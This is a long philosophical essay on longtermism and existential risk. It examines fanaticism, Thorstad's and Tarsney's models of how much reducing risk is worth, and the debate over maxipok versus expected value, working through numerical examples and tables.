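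Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad outcomes can be less plausible than a limit on how good they can be, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when many have come before it. A donor who accepts a limit only for good outcomes might therefore avoid fanaticism about happiness but still face it about suffering.

### A defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson goes further, arguing that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives even for someone who doesn't already accept expected value. One of his arguments resembles the devil's tickets, and another adapts Parfit's objection about ancient Egypt. If the value of all lives has an upper limit, each new life adds less the more good lives there have already been. A donor choosing between a safe option and a gamble might then have to ask archaeologists how many Egyptians there were and how happy they were, although her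 choice can't affect them.

She could avoid this by applying the limit only to the difference her own action makes. But then the value of a project would depend on how people divided the work. A thousand donors who each add a trillion lives would each reach the limit, for a total of a thousand trillion, while one person who did the whole project would reach it only once.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes choose the safe option even though they know they would prefer the gamble whatever further facts they learned. This is hard to defend, because if the donor knows she would take the gamble whatever she read in the archaeologists' report, she seems to have no reason to refuse it beforehand.

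The main argument against fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. This weakens the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, but it also weakens the case for acting on tiny probabilities. People who can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000,000 are unlikely to know whether their donation has a 10^-15 or a 10^-25 chance of preventing extinction.

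Another way out is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. If the threshold is one in a million, the donor can ignore both the mugger and a 10^-8 reduction in risk. But if 100,000 donors each lowered the risk by 10^-8, together they would lower it by one in a thousand, well above the threshold. Under this rule, the project would be worth funding if they decided as a group but not if each decided alone. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't refute the case for focusing on the far future.

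### Whether realistic reductions are tiny

A donor doesn't have to resolve the paradox if the probabilities she can affect aren't tiny. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* compares the case to voting in an election. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth £100 to each of 50 million people. The expected benefit of voting is £5 billion × 10^-7 = £500, and few people think it fanatical to vote for that reason.

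Reducing existential risk can have the same structure. If a programme lowers the risk by one in a thousand and needs 100,000 equal donations, each donor's share of the reduction is 10^-8. That share is a small part of a substantial effect, since the whole programme would save 8 million present lives in expectation. At ordinary accident rates, the chance that a seat belt saves its wearer's life on a short drive is also very roughly 10^-8, and people still wear them.

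This is a good defence of Bostrom's calculation with 10^16 lives if the programme really has an effect of about that size. It doesn't work for his calculation with 10^52 lives, where he considered a risk reduction of 10^-20. That is ten thousand times smaller than the chance Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging". Lowering the risk by one in a thousand would take 10^17 donors, each with that effect.

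The larger estimate, of 10^52 lives, also makes it easy to construct new versions of Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues from realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future. If buying the drink had a 10^-40 chance of preventing extinction, and the estimate had a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the pint would be worth 0.01 × 10^52 × 10^-40 = 10^10 lives in expectation. Nobody could say with any confidence whether buying it was more likely to prevent extinction or to cause it.

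So the donor has good reason to use Bostrom's lowest estimate and to ask for evidence that a project measurably reduces risk, at least when enough people support it. She loses little by ignoring the largest estimates, because even on the lowest one, a real reduction of 10^-8 is worth 100 million lives if the other premises hold.

### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

Many people think extinction would be terrible for reasons that have little to do with the number of future lives. Parfit expected people to agree with him about his three outcomes even if they cared less about the sum of happiness than about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. When Coleman and colleagues asked participants why extinction would be bad, the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of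 those who died.

In 2013, Bostrom listed several such reasons. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 described the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that people generally share. This project includes the search for knowledge, artistic traditions, the hope for a more just society, and people's interest in their children's and grandchildren's lives. Adams thought we owe it some loyalty. Extinction would end the project, and permanent stagnation or tyranny would cut most of it short.

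Bostrom added that we may have a duty to our ancestors to look after what they left us and pass it on. People alive today also want to go on living, and many want their families, countries or religions to outlast them. An existential catastrophe would frustrate these wishes. Neither argument requires the second premise, and the one from present people's interests doesn't require the third either.

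He also suggested that a majority of the world's population would probably favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation, which would matter to someone who thinks policy should follow informed democratic opinion. The evidence for this is mixed. The reminder about the long term led many more participants to accept Parfit's view, but the training in expected value did not change people's priorities. Neither experiment is much like real deliberation.

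These reasons can also favour different actions from those totalism favours. On Adams's view, continuity with the past matters, so a collapse that destroyed every existing culture would be a great loss even if an equally large and happy civilisation arose ten thousand years later. A totalist would mostly regret the delay and the deaths. For the same reason, if machines with good lives replaced humanity, those lives would make up for much less of the loss on Adams's view than on totalism.

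Valuing the survival of the human project, rather than the number of future lives, supports a much weaker priority, because the stakes no longer grow with the population. A project that lasts a billion years isn't obviously a thousand times as important as one that lasts a million. Suppose a donor thinks the survival of the project matters as much as the lives of everyone now alive. Cutting existential risk by 10^-8 is then worth 160 lives, 80 for the people now alive and 80 for the project, so she should prefer a malaria programme that saves 200 people for the same money. If she thought the project mattered a thousand times as much as everyone now alive, the reduction would be worth about 80,000 lives, still less than a thousandth of Bostrom's figure of 100 million.

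For larger reductions in risk, the difference between these views matters less. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million present lives in expectation, even without counting the project or the future. A government that could do this at a reasonable cost would have a strong reason to do so on almost any of these views. A small donor with the same values would have to compare her options case by case, and reducing existential risk would often not be the best one.

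## What a reduction in risk is worth if later risks remain

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for a 10^-8 reduction in risk depends on a premise he doesn't list, that if humanity survives this century, it has a good chance of surviving most of the next billion years. But getting through this century doesn't protect humanity from the dangers of later ones. If those are just as great, humanity will probably die out before most of the 10^16 people in his lowest estimate are born.

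### A model with the same risk in every century

Toby Ord proposed a simple model that makes this premise explicit. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) used the model to object to prioritizing existential risk.

Suppose each century humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, so this century contributes v(1 − r) to the expected value of the future. Humanity survives the next one too with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The sum over all centuries is

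v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries, although the model sets no limit on how long humanity can last. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century's v and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

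f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. If r is 20 per cent, halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. If r is 2 per cent, halving it raises the chance by one percentage point, and survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only v.

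If ten billion people live in a century, halving this century's risk is still worth five billion lives, and any government that could do it should. The model makes much more difference to the value of tiny reductions. With Bostrom's population of one billion and lives of 100 years, v is a billion lives. At a constant risk of 20 per cent, lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 is then worth 10^-8 × 5 billion = 50 lives, rather than 100 million. A donor with a person-affecting view would get a similar figure by counting only people alive today.

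### Why pessimism weakens the case

Advocates of reducing existential risk often stress how high it is. Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. High estimates seem to strengthen the case for reducing the risk, because in most areas of life a likely threat deserves more attention than an unlikely one.

Thorstad argues that high estimates of existential risk usually weaken the case for reducing it. In the simple model, a higher risk per century doesn't change the value of halving this century's risk, because there is more risk to remove but the expected future being saved is shorter. A higher risk does lower the value of removing a fixed amount. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.5v when every century carries a 2 per cent risk, but only 0.05v when every century carries a 20 per cent risk, where v is the value of one century.

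This paradox applies only to people who are pessimistic about later centuries as well as this one. If later risk is 0.1 per cent a century whatever happens now, halving a present risk of 20 per cent is worth ten times as much as halving a risk of 2 per cent. The case for prevention is therefore strongest when risk is high now and low later.

Thorstad also checked whether other assumptions could support the pessimist's position. One is that later centuries might be worth more than this one, for example because more people will live in them. If a century's value grows in proportion to the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v at a constant 20 per cent risk, compared with 0.1v without growth. But at 0.2 per cent, the same cut is worth almost 50,000v, so growth makes the level of later risk matter even more.

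Fast enough exponential growth in the value of each century could make the expected value of the future infinite despite any constant risk. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, each century would have to be worth at least 25 per cent more than the last, forever. Thorstad finds such growth implausible. If average income started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1 per cent a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

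The donor might instead lower risk in every century, perhaps by founding an institution that lasts. If she cut the risk in each century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, the future would be worth about 4.6v instead of 4v. A permanent cut of nine-tenths would add 45v, but it's hard to see how anyone could arrange that today.

### Three alleged mistakes

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. It grew out of Thorstad's working paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

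The first mistake Thorstad alleges is confusing the risk over the whole future with the risk in one century. Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 has to be a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any point in the next billion years. After such a reduction, humanity must have at least a 10^-8 chance of surviving ten million centuries. If the risk per century, r, is constant, that chance is (1 − r)^10,000,000, which reaches 10^-8 only if r is below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million). Since many researchers put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, he concludes that Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction is enormous.

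This conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the donor has to bring the later risk down herself. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that risk will be negligible after this century anyway. Lowering this century's risk by one in ten million then raises the chance of surviving a billion years by 10^-8. The donor still needs a reason to expect later centuries to be safe.

The second mistake Thorstad alleges is ignoring background risk, the dangers that a project leaves untouched. His example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that Earth would support ten billion people for a million years, so 10^16 years of life were at stake. If the biological risk is 2 per cent a century, the programme lowers it by 0.02 percentage points and saves 2 × 10^12 years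 of life, at a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life.

But if humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent in every century, then even if it escapes a biological catastrophe, a different catastrophe will probably destroy it soon afterwards. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $50 per year of life if the programme reduces biological risk in all centuries, and to $250 if it does so only in this one. He puts the cost of the best global health programmes at roughly $100 per year of life, so under these assumptions the donor should choose the biological programme in the first case and global health in the second. If total risk instead fell to 0.1 per cent after this century, the same one-century reduction would cost only about $1.25 per year of life.

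The third alleged mistake is to assume that humanity will have as many people as its surroundings can support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the number is well below two. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-8 would then save at most 300 future lives.

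Some people expect groups that have many children to reverse the decline in birth rates, or technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are also falling quickly in those groups, and that washing machines and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline. His evidence makes a smaller population plausible, but is a weak basis for predicting how many children people will want in two thousand years. The expected number of future people depends heavily on the chance that the trend eventually reverses. It also depends on digital minds, which might multiply much faster than humans if their makers designed them to.

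### A time of perils

All these calculations give very different results if existential risk is high now but will become permanently very low once humanity gets through this period. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, borrowing a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v + 999v = 1,000v, so halving this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 1,000v = 100v. This is two hundred times as much as it would be worth if the risk stayed at 20 per cent in later centuries.

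If the danger lasts for ten centuries, including this one, humanity has to survive nine more after this one before it is safe. The chance of surviving those nine is 0.8^9, or about 13 per cent, so halving this century's risk is worth only about 14v. The table gives the value of halving a 20 per cent risk this century for other combinations.

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
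|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 | 4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

These figures are five times as large as the ones in Thorstad's own table, which is for a cut of a tenth. (At one point in a draft of the paper he says that such a cut is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries and later risk is 0.1 per cent, but his formula gives 16.)

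For a reduction in risk today to be worth a great deal, the danger has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to stay alive, but the second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do today, so it would make more sense for them to enjoy the time they have.

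### Will later centuries be safer?

Bostrom expected little risk after technological maturity because he thought humanity would have settled space, would have no dangerous technologies left to discover, and would have better foresight with the help of superintelligent advisers.

Thorstad replies that settling other planets would mainly protect people from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Ord estimates the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, so removing all of it would hardly change his total of one in six. A spacecraft could carry an engineered virus to Mars, and a few colonists probably wouldn't stop a hostile machine that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer, but they are probably thousands of years away. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting another five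 thousand years.

Thorstad also points out that pessimists blame today's high risk on powerful new technology, and that future technology will be even more powerful. Bostrom can answer that there will eventually be nothing left to discover. But people would still know how to make the dangerous technologies already discovered, so they would also need lasting defences against them.

Others hope that humanity will become wiser. Sagan thought that our power had outgrown our wisdom, and Ord suggests that humanity could acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad thinks this is too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk. If the world united, prevention would become at most twenty times as important to the government of a country with a twentieth of the world's people, and he thinks pessimists need a much larger change. But nobody knows how much safer the world would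 be if governments cared twenty times as much, so this doesn't put a limit on how far risk could fall.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some assumptions, this spending eventually drives risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of risk, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to steer one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which pessimists usually deny.

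None of this addresses Bostrom's point about superintelligent advisers. Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote, and in an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he limits his doubts to arguments that don't appeal to AI. The gap is large because many pessimists consider AI both the greatest danger and the most likely way to end the other dangers.

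*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post criticising Thorstad, argues that people face the danger from the arrival of superintelligence only once. But that alone isn't enough to make the future long. Suppose 15 percentage points of this century's 20 per cent risk come from AI and never return, while the other five recur every century. Survival is then worth 20v instead of 5v, which is still far from astronomical.

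The post also suggests that a benevolent superintelligence with control over the world might eliminate the remaining risks. If it did so permanently, survival would be worth enormously more. But a system with that much control could also impose a permanent tyranny, and a donor who relies on such a system for safety has to count that possibility among this century's risks.

### A small chance of permanent safety

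The time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. Suppose this century's risk is 20 per cent, and a donor thinks later risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent a century. Survival is worth 5v if later risk is 20 per cent and 1,000v if it is 0.1 per cent. The correct method is to average these values, which gives about 500v, nearly all of it from the safer possibility. If she averaged the two risks first, she would get about 10 per cent and wrongly conclude that survival was worth only 10v.

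The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this kind of reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025), arguing that there is a reasonable chance of reaching a state with almost no risk of extinction and that Thorstad's corrections leave the expected value of the future enormous. If there were a 1 per cent chance of ten million safe centuries after this one, survival would be worth at least 100,000v.

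Thorstad conceded in a forum comment that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong enough time of perils can make reducing risk astronomically valuable on many assumptions. He describes his work as "shedding zeroes", meaning that each objection removes some of the value and several together might remove enough. The gain is smaller on Bostrom's lowest population estimate, where a one-in-a-million chance of ten million safe centuries raises the value of survival from 5v to 15v. To make that value astronomical, the donor would also have to count futures in space or vast populations of digital minds, which would bring back the problem of fanaticism.

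### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

Unpredictable events may also erase a donor's effect on the far future. Christian Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tested how much this matters by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

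Tarsney deliberately chose a low figure for this second effect. He assumed that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of work available in that time, so on that assumption it would raise the chance of survival by about 2 × 10^-14.

After the thousand years, some event may cancel the benefit. Humanity could die out anyway, in which case saving it earlier no longer makes a difference. Or, if humanity had not been saved, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place, so that the extinction would no longer matter. Tarsney combines both possibilities into a single annual rate, r. The chance that the benefit still exists after t years is e^(−rt), so the benefit lasts 1/r years on average.

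If humanity stays on Earth and each year is worth 6 billion years of healthy life, the expected gain is roughly 2 × 10^-14 × 6 × 10^9 × 1/r = 0.00012/r years of healthy life, where r is the remaining annual risk of extinction. If r is one in ten thousand, the gain is 1.2 years, compared with 10,000 from the health programme. The work on existential risk produces a larger expected gain only if r is below about 1.2 in a hundred million, or roughly one in a million per century.

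In Tarsney's other model, humanity starts settling space after a thousand years and expands in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so lasting ten times as long can make its future about ten thousand times as valuable. Existential risk work then does better than the health programme if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3 per cent a century. The table shows the value of existential risk work as a multiple of the health programme's.

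| Annual rate of cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

The results for space depend on how fast people expand. Thorstad suggests that settlers would have little reason to leave a planet until they had filled it, which would take about a thousand years. At that pace, the rate has to be almost ten times lower before existential risk work does better.

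Tarsney doesn't think anyone can estimate r with confidence, so he asks how much credence a reasonable person must give to favourable values. If there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle space and, given that it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is at most one in a million a year, existential risk work is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. He concludes that someone who maximises expected value should probably still favour existential risk work.

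But this conclusion depends on very unlikely events. The chance that the donation makes the difference to humanity's survival and that both favourable conditions hold is 2 × 10^-14 × 10^-6 = 2 × 10^-20. Tarsney accepts that a donor wary of fanaticism has a reason to hesitate.

She has much less reason to if her money reduces risk by more than he assumed. One estimate he cites implies that $1 million could lower the risk of extinction by about one in ten million. With an effect that large, the work would do better than the health programme even if humanity never left Earth, as long as r was below 6 per cent a year, which means the benefit would have to last only about 17 years on average.

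## Maxipok and expected value: when they agree and when they differ

Bostrom, Thorstad and Tarsney all measure a donor's effect on the far future by how much she changes humanity's chance of survival. She might also change how good the future is if humanity does survive, for example by helping to write a constitution that lasts for millions of years. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, counts only her effect on the probability of existential catastrophe. Expected value counts both effects, so it can rank the same options differently from maxipok.

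### The rule and its caveats

In 2002, Bostrom worded maxipok as "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", defining an okay outcome as any that avoids existential disaster. His 2013 wording is almost identical, with "catastrophe" in place of "disaster". He meant both versions for people choosing impartially.

Bostrom called maxipok at best "a rule of thumb, a prima facie suggestion", because people have other moral aims besides preventing existential disasters. He hoped it would help people set priorities. Donors like to feel good about their gifts, and they get little of that feeling from giving to prevent a danger that isn't yet hurting anyone.

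Bostrom is less guarded elsewhere. In 2003 he wrote that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". Near the end of the 2013 paper, he claimed that "given certain assumptions" making the right decision simplifies to following maxipok. Most later debate is about what those assumptions are and whether they are true.

### Three similar rules

Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, maximising the chance of survival, and maximising expected value. Suppose a government is choosing among three policies, and that extinction is worth 0 and permanent tyranny is worth 5.

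| Policy | Chance of extinction | Chance of permanent tyranny | Otherwise | Chance of survival | Chance of an OK outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 16% | A future worth 100 | 96% | 80% | 80.8 |
| B | 12% | 0% | A future worth 90 | 88% | 88% | 79.2 |
| C | 15% | 0% | A future worth 100 | 85% | 85% | 85 |

A government that only wanted to avoid extinction would choose A, but maxipok favours B because a permanent tyranny is also an existential catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill has complained that people easily conflate existential risk with extinction risk. Under policy A, the existential risk is 20 per cent, while the extinction risk is 4 per cent.

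C has the higher expected value. Bostrom described maxipok as "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning that it treats all sufficiently good outcomes alike. It therefore gives no weight to the good future under B being a tenth worse than the one under C.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Extinction is the worst case under all three policies, so maximin favours one only if it would give people a better time before the end. Bostrom pointed out that we can never rule extinction out, since a collapse of the physical vacuum that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment. He joked that maximin therefore implies "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

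### When only two values are possible

Maxipok and expected value always agree if the future can have only two values. Call them L for any existential catastrophe and H for any OK outcome, and let p be the probability of an OK outcome. The expected value is

(1 − p)L + pH = L + p(H − L)

Since H is greater than L, a higher p always means a higher expected value. Changing the 90 in the table to 100 and the 5 to 0 gives expected values of 80, 88 and 85, and policy B ranks first under both rules.

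A donor who accepts an upper limit on value, or who dislikes risk, would also choose B in this case, because she prefers a higher chance of the better outcome. She might disagree with a totalist about how much to pay for that higher chance, but they would rank the policies the same way.

Real futures won't have exactly two values. Maxipok is still a good approximation if the differences among OK futures are small enough, but how small depends on how much the options differ in risk. If a donor can only reduce existential risk by 10^-8, improving every OK future by slightly more than one part in 10^8 would do more good. Bostrom's argument that tiny reductions in risk are worth a great deal therefore applies equally to tiny permanent improvements.

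### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

Beckstead (2013) objected to maxipok in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He agreed that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future, but denied that this gives existential risk any special status. Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with speeding up technology and with ordinary good works, but not with other ways of permanently changing the far future.

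Beckstead calls these trajectory changes. He pictures the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Thomas Edison probably didn't change the trajectory much by inventing the light bulb, since somebody else would have invented it a little later. The framers of the United States Constitution, by contrast, could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is hard to change now that Americans have built a legal system around it. Trajectory changes range from tiny, such as losing a well-loved species of dolphin, to extreme, such as preventing human extinction.

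His examples show that accidents of history can matter for centuries, which is far short of a million years. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a later post on the EA Forum, accordingly lists being "sticky" as a condition for a trajectory change.

Beckstead grants that extinction would be far worse than social norms that make the future a millionth worse. But the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where to spend money, because the smaller problem may be much easier to solve. He proposes replacing the conclusion that existential risk matters most with the broader conclusion that trajectory changes matter most.

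Bostrom answered by email, and Beckstead published the reply with his post. Bostrom wrote that anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best" and achieves "perfect sterility". He also pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since a civilisation permanently stuck in a radically worse state would have suffered one.

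He then wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful "to the extent that likely ...", very good and very bad. If plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are, people need a more complicated calculation. He thought extinction fitted the two-category picture well, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. He also conceded that humanity's values and ability to coordinate might vary by degrees, as might their effects on the long-term outcome.

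Beckstead responded that Bostrom's argument alone can't show that reducing existential risk is the best way to help the far future, unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilisations end up close to the best path.

Beckstead also thought his view favoured broad efforts, such as improving education, science and political systems, because nobody can predict which particular changes will last. Bostrom replied that maxipok is neutral between direct and indirect methods, so it may favour broad efforts too. Unpredictability is also an awkward reason to support them. If nobody could have foreseen the influence of Jesus's life, as Beckstead says, it is hard to be confident that better schools will make the world better rather than worse in a million years.

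### Two ways to raise expected value

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi separate the two effects mathematically. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the donor wastes her time or money.

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if she does x, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if she does x and no existential catastrophe happens, and Kb is the same value under the baseline.

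If an existential catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of x is Px × Kx, and that of the baseline is Pb × Kb. The difference between them is

gain = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no existential catastrophe occurs. Maxipok ranks actions by Px alone, which gives the same ranking as the first term.

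The second term can be misleading, because Kx also depends on which futures an action saves. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be governed well or badly. If governed well, it survives and its future is worth 100. If governed badly, it has an even chance of extinction and otherwise a future worth 60. Then Pb is 75 per cent, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 65, and Kb is 65/0.75, or about 87. A programme that prevents all the extinctions raises the expected value to 80. Its existential impact is about 21.7 and its trajectory impact is about −6.7. The trajectory impact is negative because the programme adds more of the mediocre futures, not because it makes any future worse. If the donor looked only at the existential impact, she would overestimate the programme's value by almost half.

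Existential catastrophes also differ in how bad they are, and some may be much worse than extinction. If an action makes catastrophes less bad without making them less likely, neither term includes the benefit. To include it, we can write Cx and Cb for the expected value of the future given a catastrophe, replace Kb in the first term with Kb − Cb, and add a third term, (1 − Px)(Cx − Cb). A donor who mainly wants to prevent enormous suffering may care most about this third term.

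### Strong World Government

MacAskill and Assadi use a case called Strong World Government to show that maxipok can recommend something harmful. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times.

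Leaving other risks aside, humanity's chance of survival is 0.99 without the world government (Pb) and 1 with it (Px). If humanity survives, the future is worth 1 without the government (Kb) and 0.95 with it (Kx). The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government is the worse option by expected value. It is still the better option under maxipok, because it removes a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and losing 5 per cent of the future's value does not count as one.

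The break-even loss is 1 per cent. In general, the government is worth having if it reduces the future's value by a fraction smaller than (Px − Pb)/Px. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, giving up 5 per cent of the future's value to remove it would be worthwhile.

The result depends on two details of the case. One is that the threat exists only this century. Suppose instead that, without the world government, bioterrorism carried a 1 per cent risk in every century, on top of a 0.1 per cent risk from everything else. In Ord's simple model, the future would be worth about 90 centuries without the government and 0.95 × 999, or about 949, centuries with it. Both rules would favour the government by a wide margin.

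The example also depends on the loss being certain and moderate, because maxipok fails only when the permanent harm isn't drastic. A more natural worry is that a powerful world government might become a tyranny nobody can overthrow. If it had a 5 per cent chance of destroying all of the future's value in that way, the expected loss would be the same as before. But permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 99 to 95 per cent, and maxipok would correctly reject the government.

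### The dichotomy assumption

Maxipok would seldom go wrong if permanent but moderate harms and benefits were very rare. MacAskill and Assadi use "dichotomy" for the assumption that, whatever we do, possible futures cluster near zero value or near one very high value. They accept that dichotomy would support maxipok if people can change the probabilities of the two clusters and differences within each cluster are comparatively small.

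They test a more precise version of maxipok, which applies only to the decisions that matter most for the long term. According to this version, any action that is close to the best in overall impact must also be close to the best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. They consider and reject three arguments for dichotomy.

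### Would surviving societies converge?

The first argument, which Bostrom suggested in his reply to Beckstead, is that perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will eventually achieve 90 per cent, much as an object that comes close enough to a planet gets pulled in.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might work out what is morally best and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments so that they can't change his mind. Competition wouldn't force him to change either, because he has no competitors. Even without a dictator, future people will probably understand the evolutionary pressures on their societies well enough to resist them together.

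A subtler version of the argument is that people get less and less from each extra pound they spend on themselves, but the value they place on spending to do good may not diminish in the same way. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x pounds on herself and 0.001 units from every pound she spends on doing good. Once she has spent £100,000 on herself, she gets more satisfaction from spending the next pound on doing good. With £200,000 she gives away half, and with £1 billion she gives away 99.99 per cent. If future people are rich enough, even weak moral motives could determine how they use nearly all their wealth.

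But some selfish desires may have no limit either. People might want to live as long as physics allows, or to own as many galaxies as they can. If many people each want to be the richest, their combined demand for wealth is unlimited. People who spend everything on moral causes could still be wrong about what is good, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the EA Forum version of the paper, defends a narrower kind of convergence. People who want to do whatever is right, without being committed to a particular answer, have a reason to share their evidence and may come to agree, whereas people who simply want to help chickens, or cows, have no such reason. This argument makes convergence more plausible among people who are open-minded about ethics, but it doesn't explain why they would control most of the future's resources or why their shared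 answer would be correct.

### A limit on how good the future can be

The second argument for dichotomy assumes that value has an upper limit and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. Suppose the value of a future with W good lives is tanh(W/10^16), which rises towards 1. A future with 10^15 lives is then worth 0.10, one with 10^16 lives is worth 0.76, and one with 10^17 is worth almost exactly 1. Since Bostrom's estimates run from 10^16 to 10^52 lives, most futures that involve settling space would be about equally good.

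Many people find such a limit intuitive. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental destruction. Few of us would trade that world for a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better.

This argument works only if the limit falls in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, surviving civilisations could still differ greatly in value. If it is so low that the world has almost reached it, extinction would prevent little further value. A limit on total value also makes decisions today depend on how many happy beings have lived elsewhere, as Wilkinson's example of the ancient Egyptians showed. If there are enough happy aliens, anything we do changes the total only slightly. The value curve is almost straight over such a small range, so a future twice as large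 would still add almost twice as much value.

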